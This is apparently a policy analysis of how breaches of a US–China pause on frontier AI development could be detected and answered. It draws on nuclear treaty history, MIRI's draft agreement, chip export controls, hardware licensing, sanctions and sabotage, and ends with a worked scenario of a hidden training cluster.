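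A response succeeds if the time to detect the violation plus the time to act on it is shorter than the catch-up time. In a hypothetical case where detection takes 4 months and restarting takes 3, the catch-up time would have to be longer than 7 months.

| When the secret programme starts | Catch-up time | Result of responding after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | Succeeds with 5 months to spare |
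| After one year | 8.61 months | Succeeds with 1.6 months to spare |
| After two years | 5.74 months | Fails by 1.3 months |

Inspectors and governments would perform equally well in all three cases. The IAEA Board took nine months to make its finding against North Korea. In this model, a delay that long would use up three-quarters of the response window at the start of a pause and would exceed the whole window a year into the pause.

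Gan also asks when two governments would choose to keep such an agreement. In his example, each values the pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a secret advance that nobody answers at 3.2. If the other side detects the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. In the deterrence calculation based on Iklé's argument, the gain G is 0.7 and the penalty L is 1.5. Cheating does not pay if the probability of detection and response together is at least

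0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32 per cent

That is encouragingly low, because a cheater would lose the pause, which it values. But one that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

Gan assumes that a government which detects a violation in time will always respond. If it responded only half the time, inspectors would need a 64 per cent chance of detecting the violation within the window. That would take about 2.6 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the costs in his example. If it responded less than 32 per cent of the time, even perfect detection would not deter cheating. A country in a two-party pause has more reason to respond than most NPT members did over North Korea or Iraq, because the violation threatens it directly, but the nuclear record gives little reason to assume that it would always respond.

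Monitoring also gets more expensive as the window shrinks, since inspectors have less time to detect a violation. In Gan's example, the window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and monitoring then costs more than the countries gain from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. A two-month delay in restarting brings the end forward to month 10.9. Gan set out to test the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which has a five-year pause.

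These dates depend heavily on the inputs. The 12-month catch-up time is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the values of 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2 are illustrative. The window would be shorter between more equal rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so the illustrative seven-month response would always be too late.

Other assumptions may make the outlook too gloomy. Gan treats being overtaken as the loss that matters, but the leader in his calibrated model would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, even if it ignored the violation and waited out the 36-month pause. The window also shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the agreement stopped that growth, the catch-up time would stay the same. A limit on new chips would therefore do more to preserve the window than a pause in training alone, although chip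 makers and their governments would probably resist it. Governments could also shorten the detection deadline each year or schedule a shorter pause.

The hardest assumption to defend may be that restarting is a credible threat, because restarting would resume the race that both countries thought too dangerous. Using his scenario's estimate of an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, Gan finds that the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than restart. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

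### How chips differ from uranium

Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, but inspectors can tell the uses apart more easily with uranium, because they can measure how far a plant has enriched it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors may have to judge what a model can do, which is harder than measuring a substance.

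Uranium also leaves traces, which inspectors in Syria could still find 17 years after the bombing. But chips that finish a prohibited training run can start lawful work the next day, and the main evidence of the run would be records that the violator controls. Inspectors would therefore depend more on continuous monitoring than they do with nuclear material.

The most important difference from the nuclear case is probably that a trained model can be copied. A model is a set of numbers, called its weights, that fit in a computer file. The United States could ship Libya's nuclear equipment to Tennessee, but nobody could be sure they had removed every copy of a model's weights. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that detection after a violator has trained and copied a model "provides information, not a warning." A response meant to prevent the model from existing may have to come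 before training ends, and training could end well before the violator overtakes anyone.

A response can still help after a model's weights have been copied, because running a powerful model for many users or on many tasks takes a lot of chips. Governments that control the chips could limit how widely a violator used the model. Scher and Thiergart also suggest securing data centres so well that the weights cannot leave, then monitoring everything the model does there. These measures would have to be in place before the violation.

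Rules for AI compute would also go out of date faster than nuclear rules. The IAEA's conversion times for plutonium can stay the same for decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say AI capabilities change over cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need continuous revision. They add that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would therefore have trouble hiring and keeping people who could recognise a violation.

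### What past inspections suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, and inspectors from an international organisation were used 4.9 per cent of the time. In multilateral treaties, inspectors from an international organisation were used 47.4 per cent of the time. These organisations were eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors.

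The paper concludes that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, with continuous remote monitoring backed up by visits. The data are consistent with this proposal but cannot show that such inspectorates work better. The percentages imply that the data include only 38 multilateral mechanisms, several of which may come from the same treaty, and more than half of the 38 did not use an international organisation's inspectors.

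An agreement between only the United States and China would probably follow the bilateral pattern, with each country judging the other's compliance and no equivalent of the IAEA Secretariat to weigh the evidence. That could be quicker than waiting for a vote of 35 governments, but other countries would have less reason to believe an accusation. All ten treaty clauses in the database that protect monitoring by satellites and other national means, and all seven that prohibit concealment from such monitoring, are in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest protecting national monitoring in a multilateral AI treaty too.

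They also found that governments tend not to request challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice, when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual monitoring readings automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. This might have helped more in Syria, where the IAEA never requested a special inspection, than in North Korea, which refused one. But frequent false alarms could make inspected countries less willing to cooperate.

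### When better monitoring reveals more secrets

Daley argues that better monitoring of AI could make agreement harder, using the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban as an example. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections were meant to help because seismometers could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty that the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

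The records that show whether a training run is lawful may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how its leading companies work. AI can extract more from these records than their owner expected, including years later, when analysis has improved. A government that fears this will hand over less data. This gives its rival more doubts, which opponents of the agreement in the rival country can use to demand more intrusive checks, and those checks increase the first government's fear of spying. Iran has voiced a similar fear about IAEA inspectors.

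Researchers have proposed ways to limit what monitoring reveals. Baker and colleagues would monitor only very large uses of compute and have devices analyse the data confidentially, so that inspectors could verify the declared work without seeing the model. Daley calls for "filterability", the inspected country's ability to check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. He doubts that anyone has yet shown this to work against a determined government. No such system can limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

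The risk of spying also varies with the type of monitoring. Epoch AI has already used public sources to locate facilities holding about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, so declaring the location of a large data centre may reveal little that a rival does not know. Checking the work inside reveals much more. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors with physical access can often make up for immature technology, but countries that agreed to this would accept the greater risk of spying that Daley describes. Governments could begin with chip counts and restrictions on the connections between chips, and leave closer inspection of the work until methods that keep it confidential have passed serious tests.

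Daley would start testing verification methods before governments commit to treaty positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. AI is changing too quickly to wait that long, so he proposes short rounds of joint testing that measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. He also wants governments to agree beforehand on which breaches are significant and what the consequences will be.

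## AI compute agreements: the responses proposed for a detected breach

The country that breaks an agreement on AI compute may well be the United States or China. Either could veto a penalty in the UN Security Council, whereas the six states that the IAEA has reported to the Council needed a permanent member to protect them. Both also have nuclear weapons, so nobody could impose inspections on them as the Council did on Iraq in 1991. A country that caught one of them cheating would need another response.

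### Two treaties between equals

The United States faced this problem in 1983, when its satellites photographed a Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the two countries' defences against each other's missiles. It required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help to guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

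American officials raised the radar privately in the Standing Consultative Commission, the two countries' forum for treaty problems, and from 1984 they publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation. The Soviet Union responded with accusations about American radars in Greenland and England. The Reagan administration stayed in the treaty but eventually refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government let American congressmen visit the site, then stopped construction. It agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and a month later its foreign minister admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

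The Soviet Union gave up its radar without a war, but the circumstances were favourable. It had never come into operation, and Gorbachev, who had inherited the project, wanted the new treaty.

A dispute over a Russian cruise missile ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, having raised the matter privately in 2013. American intelligence later said that Russia had disguised the tests by flying the missile long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed in some circumstances, and short distances from a mobile one. Neither kind of test alone showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia at first denied that the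 missile existed, then said its range was under 500 km. It also accused the United States of violations.

After talks failed, the United States restricted trade with two Russian companies in December 2017 and announced research on its own missile, since the INF Treaty allowed research but not testing. In February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal, partly because the treaty did not bind China. The treaty ended that August, and the United States tested a previously banned missile 16 days later. Russia kept its missiles, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy more. At best, the American response restored the balance between the two countries, since both could now build the kind of missile Russia already had.

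The United States could withhold something Gorbachev wanted, but it seems to have had little to offer Vladimir Putin that he valued more than the missile. Both disputes took about six years, but in Gan's model of an AI pause, other countries would have a year at most.

The table gives a rough comparison of the responses that researchers have proposed for AI.

| Response | Who decides | Time to take effect | Reversible? |
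|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and challenge inspections | A council set up by the agreement | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Cutting off chips and servicing | Governments of the supplier countries | Years, for chips already installed | Yes |
| Hardware licences that lapse | The governments that sign the licences | Days to weeks | Yes, unless the chip disables itself permanently |
| Resuming development | The injured government | Months | Partly, because trained models can be copied |
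| Sanctions | Each government | Months to years | Yes |
| Sabotage or attack | The attacking government | Hours to days, once prepared | Mostly no |

### Questions, inspections and a council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit whose researchers expect artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement to prevent ASI from being built prematurely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000) to be in a declared and monitored facility.

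Article XI of the draft sets out what happens when one country suspects another:

1. The accuser notifies the accused government, the agreement's Executive Council and the head of its technical staff. The accused must acknowledge this within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days.
2. If the explanation does not resolve the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection. Once the Council calls for one, the accused must open the site within 24 hours.
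3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which may include military force.

The five-day limit is half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues think it may still be too long, and they are probably right, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three days. During the 24 hours before an inspection, other countries may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. That would stop someone from driving away with the chips, but they could still send a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second cable in under half an hour.

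The larger difficulty is that the Council acts only by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China. Either country, if accused, could therefore block the inspection, the finding and every penalty. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council to reach a finding.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying that the Council's make-up reflects where power over AI lies. Each of the two countries would run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical staff collected, so China would not need American consent to conclude that the United States was cheating. But China would need that consent for any joint response, and third countries would have only the two rivals' conflicting accounts to rely on.

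MIRI's researchers have also written a version without the veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a 15-member council that could approve an inspection or find a violation by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and other countries would elect the remaining ten members. An accused council member would have one vote and no veto. This is fairer to the accuser, but a superpower would have less reason to join. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 partly because it expected other governments to outvote it.

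### Cutting off chips and servicing

Supplier governments could stop selling chips, spare parts and chip-making equipment to a violator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which reviews 20 mechanisms by how ready they are to use, lists export controls among the few enforcement methods that governments can use today. Export controls work because so few companies make advanced chips, and they will work less well if production spreads. Smugglers already get around them through third countries.

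A cut-off also has little effect on the chips that a violator already has. If 9 per cent of a cluster's chips fail each year and the operator cannot replace them, the cluster still has more than 95 per cent of its computing power after six months. A cut-off mainly stops the violator from adding chips, and in Gan's model this limit would keep the response window from shrinking.

Supply cut-offs would also affect the two countries differently. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the United States already restricts what China can buy. Withholding chips that China already cannot get would be a weak penalty, so the United States would first have to relax its controls as part of the agreement. China has fewer ways to restrict American access to chips, although its dominance in processing rare-earth metals gives it some leverage over manufacturers.

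### Chips that need permission to run

A hardware licence could switch off chips that a country already has. Each chip would need a digitally signed certificate that expired after a set period or amount of use. Without a new certificate, the chip would slow down or stop. In one scheme that Ansari describes, its performance falls to 1 per cent of normal. In another, engineers scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential function. Ten thousand of these circuits, at about 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

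*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of licensing as enforcement before the fact and compares it to an employer withholding tax from wages. Seizing illegal chips after an inspection is more like collecting unpaid tax. Licences also reverse the usual default, as snapback did for sanctions on Iran, because the chips stop working unless the governments with signing power agree to renew the licences.

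If both the United States and China have to sign licence renewals, either can shut down the other's data centres, including those that run hospitals and banks, over a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel. If one signature is enough, a violator can renew its own licences. A larger group of governments could vote on renewals, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. He rates the technology as needing research and the politics as speculative, since many states would refuse to give outsiders this power.

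The other objection is timing. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Licences are therefore unlikely to be available before the early 2030s. Millions of older chips without the hardware would still exist, and a government planning to cheat would presumably hide those.

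Ansari thinks a sensible standard is hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as IAEA seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Inspectors could check the chips in declared data centres for signs of tampering, but not those in a cluster they had not found.

### Resuming development, and sanctions

Resuming one's own AI development requires no council and no new technology. It is a weak threat, however, because restarting may be more dangerous than letting the violator go ahead, as Gan identified. It is also hard to reverse, because if both countries train more capable models and then reconcile, the models still exist.

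A government can shorten the delay by preparing while the agreement is still in force. The United States tested its missile so soon after the INF Treaty ended because it had already done preparation that the treaty permitted. An AI agreement could similarly let each country keep a trained team, maintained data centres and a plan for restarting, but the same preparations would help a government that wanted to cheat.

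Sanctions would be slower. The final nuclear agreement with Iran came three years after the EU banned Iranian oil, while a prohibited training run might last a few months. The United States and China also trade so much that serious sanctions would hurt both, which gives the wronged country a reason to hold back. The threat of sanctions might still deter a violation, as Nicholas Miller found it did for countries that depended on American trade. In the INF case, however, the United States sanctioned only two companies, with no visible effect.

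### Sabotage and attack

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows a country to take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that someone is building ASI, or is about to, in violation of the agreement. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and the bombing of data centres. The target may be a member or an outsider. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in emergencies.

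A country does not need the Council's approval to attack. It must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards and can penalise it if it was unnecessary or disproportionate.

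With a two-member Council, that review has the same defect as the finding of a violation. If China bombed an American data centre, it could veto any conclusion that it had acted wrongly. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe, because no nuclear power has agreed in advance to accept an air raid without retaliating. Scher and colleagues reply that countries would act in self-defence whatever an agreement said, and that writing the rules down makes the threat clearer and misuse easier to identify. This is a reasonable argument for limiting attacks, but it does not show that countries would observe the limits during one.

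They cite the Stuxnet computer worm, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents, all against countries without nuclear weapons. These precedents are not encouraging, because Stuxnet set Iran back only briefly and inspectors lost access after both bombings. An attack on a data centre could likewise end the inspections that the coalition would need to certify that the danger was over.

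Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang centre their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on the threat of sabotage. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage from AI, and that each can already disrupt the other's projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". A country would begin with spying, then use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run without revealing itself. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

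This kind of deterrence needs no treaty. The country that responds is the one in danger, so it has a strong reason to act. A successful attack also takes away the violator's gain, which sanctions do not.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that countries could maintain a stable balance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI development. Each country would have to be able to see its rival's progress and disrupt it, and it could lose both abilities if developers came to need fewer chips. Security at AI companies would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Barnett and Scher think AI would advance more slowly under these conditions, but they rate the risk of war as high.

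Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger. Retaliation follows an attack that nobody could mistake, whereas sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists and depends on a guess about what a rival is building. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies judge 90 per cent of projects correctly, whether or not they are dangerous. When the agencies raise an alarm, the probability that it is justified is

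(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent

Two-thirds of the alarms would therefore be about harmless projects. A government could wait for better evidence before bombing, but it might act too late. Covert sabotage would do less harm than bombing if the alarm were false, which is one reason to place it early in the sequence of responses.

Fear of sabotage could push the United States and China towards an agreement with inspections, if one account of the NPT's origins is right. One of the 43 works on lessons from nuclear history reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) argues that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. Inspections would give both sides better evidence than their spies could.

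### Whether a strong response is necessary

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that an agreement on artificial superintelligence (ASI) might need very little enforcement. They start from the usual argument for racing, that the first country to build ASI will gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they say, a race could provoke an attack by rivals, and the winner could lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Whoever did control it could also overthrow their own country's democracy. They conclude that a well-informed government would prefer that nobody built ASI, and would race only if it thought others were racing.

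Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the probability that the other side keeps the agreement, then keeping it is worth 10q and breaking it is worth 2q + (1 − q). Keeping it is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Even quite poor verification could provide that much confidence.

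The result depends on assuming that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. Gan assumes the opposite, so in his model somebody has to be ready to respond to a breach. The disagreement is about what governments believe. The trust dilemma is the better description if leaders think they would probably lose control of ASI, but leaders who think their own engineers could manage it have a reason to cheat.

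Leaders probably hold a range of views on this, and those views could change during a long pause. Governments also sometimes fail to control their own scientists, which is how South Korea explained its enrichment experiments. Katzke and Futerman also rely on some responses to cheating. They expect the fear of conflict to restrain governments, and in their model a country that detects cheating also starts racing. Still, they give good reason to doubt that an agreement would need airstrikes to survive, at least between governments that share their view of the danger.

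### Leaving the agreement

A government that no longer wants to comply may prefer to leave openly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how an agreement limiting training compute should end. He assumes that NATO's members and China sign it, that some less capable countries stay out, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, the main harm to a government that breaks its word is damage to its reputation.

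He recommends that the agreement last five years. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions under which countries could safely relax the limits. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A fixed date is easy to verify, but Finke notes that developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race. Governments may also see little point in punishing a violation shortly before the limits end.

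Any signatory could leave sooner, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke bases this period on how fast countries can build data centres. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has enough chips to match the leading signatories and is starting construction. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take 12. With four months' notice, signatories could be free of the limits by the time the outsider finished. If there were no such outsider, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

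The MIRI draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. During that year the departing country must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and afterwards it can still face Protective Actions. This is a stricter version of Goldschmidt's idea that a country leaving the NPT should remain under safeguards. But a government leaving to build powerful AI is unlikely to give up its chips voluntarily. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties did not bring North Korea back. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, or put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

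The right notice period depends on whether the danger comes from outside the agreement or from another signatory. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so the United States could lose its lead if it had to wait 12 months while an equally capable outsider built freely. But four months may be too short if the danger is another signatory. An agreement that limits only training would let a country build its data centres lawfully and then give notice, much as an NPT member can stockpile enriched uranium before it leaves. The other signatories would have four months to match construction that might take them 12. Limiting the chips themselves would reduce this advantage.

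### An undeclared cluster in month 12

Suppose the United States and China have paused AI development, with the leader six months ahead. In month 8 the follower secretly resumes work, and in month 10 it starts a prohibited training run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 undeclared H100s. The run would take about 145 days under the assumptions used for earlier training runs. The leader finds the cluster at the end of month 12, when the run has 84 days left. The follower would overtake the leader about 163 days after the discovery, according to the simplified version of Gan's formula.

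The next table compares the responses. The five days for a reply and one day for access come from the MIRI draft, and the 90 days for restarting come from the example used with Gan's model. All the other delays are invented.

| Response | Delays | Takes effect | Stops the run (ends day 84)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote by a 15-member council | 5 days for a reply, 10 to approve an inspection, 1 for access, 14 to inspect, 21 to reach a finding, 30 to shut the cluster down | Day 81 | Yes, with 3 days to spare |
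| Automatic halt to chip supplies | 5 for a reply, 10 for technical staff to confirm the breach | Day 15 | No |
| Automatic lapse of 30-day licences | The same 15, then up to 30 for the last licences to expire | Day 45 | Yes, with 39 days to spare |
| Resumed development | 14 to decide, 90 to restart | Day 104 | No, but 59 days before the leader loses its lead |

The council succeeds only if the accused government cooperates at every step. On a two-member council, that government could end the process on day 15 by vetoing the inspection. Halting chip supplies is quick but almost useless against this run, which would finish less than a day late even if 9 per cent of the chips failed each year. Licences work well if the hidden chips have them, but that is unlikely for many years.

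Resuming development keeps the leader ahead but does not stop the prohibited model. If the leader had dismantled its data centres and needed four months to build a new one instead of three to restart, it would be ready on day 136, with less than a month to spare. If building took a year, the follower would overtake it.

These results depend on when the leader finds the cluster. If the leader finds it a month later, the run has only 54 days left and the council is too late to stop it. The licences still stop the run, but with nine days to spare. The leader can still restart in time, but with about a month to spare instead of two.

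The leader could begin preparing its data centres to restart as soon as it finds the cluster, as the United States prepared its missile before the INF Treaty ended, and stop if the council succeeds. If it waits for the council's finding on day 51 before deciding whether to restart, it will be ready on day 155, only eight days before the follower overtakes it. The follower might see early preparations as a violation too, so the agreement would need to specify which ones were allowed.
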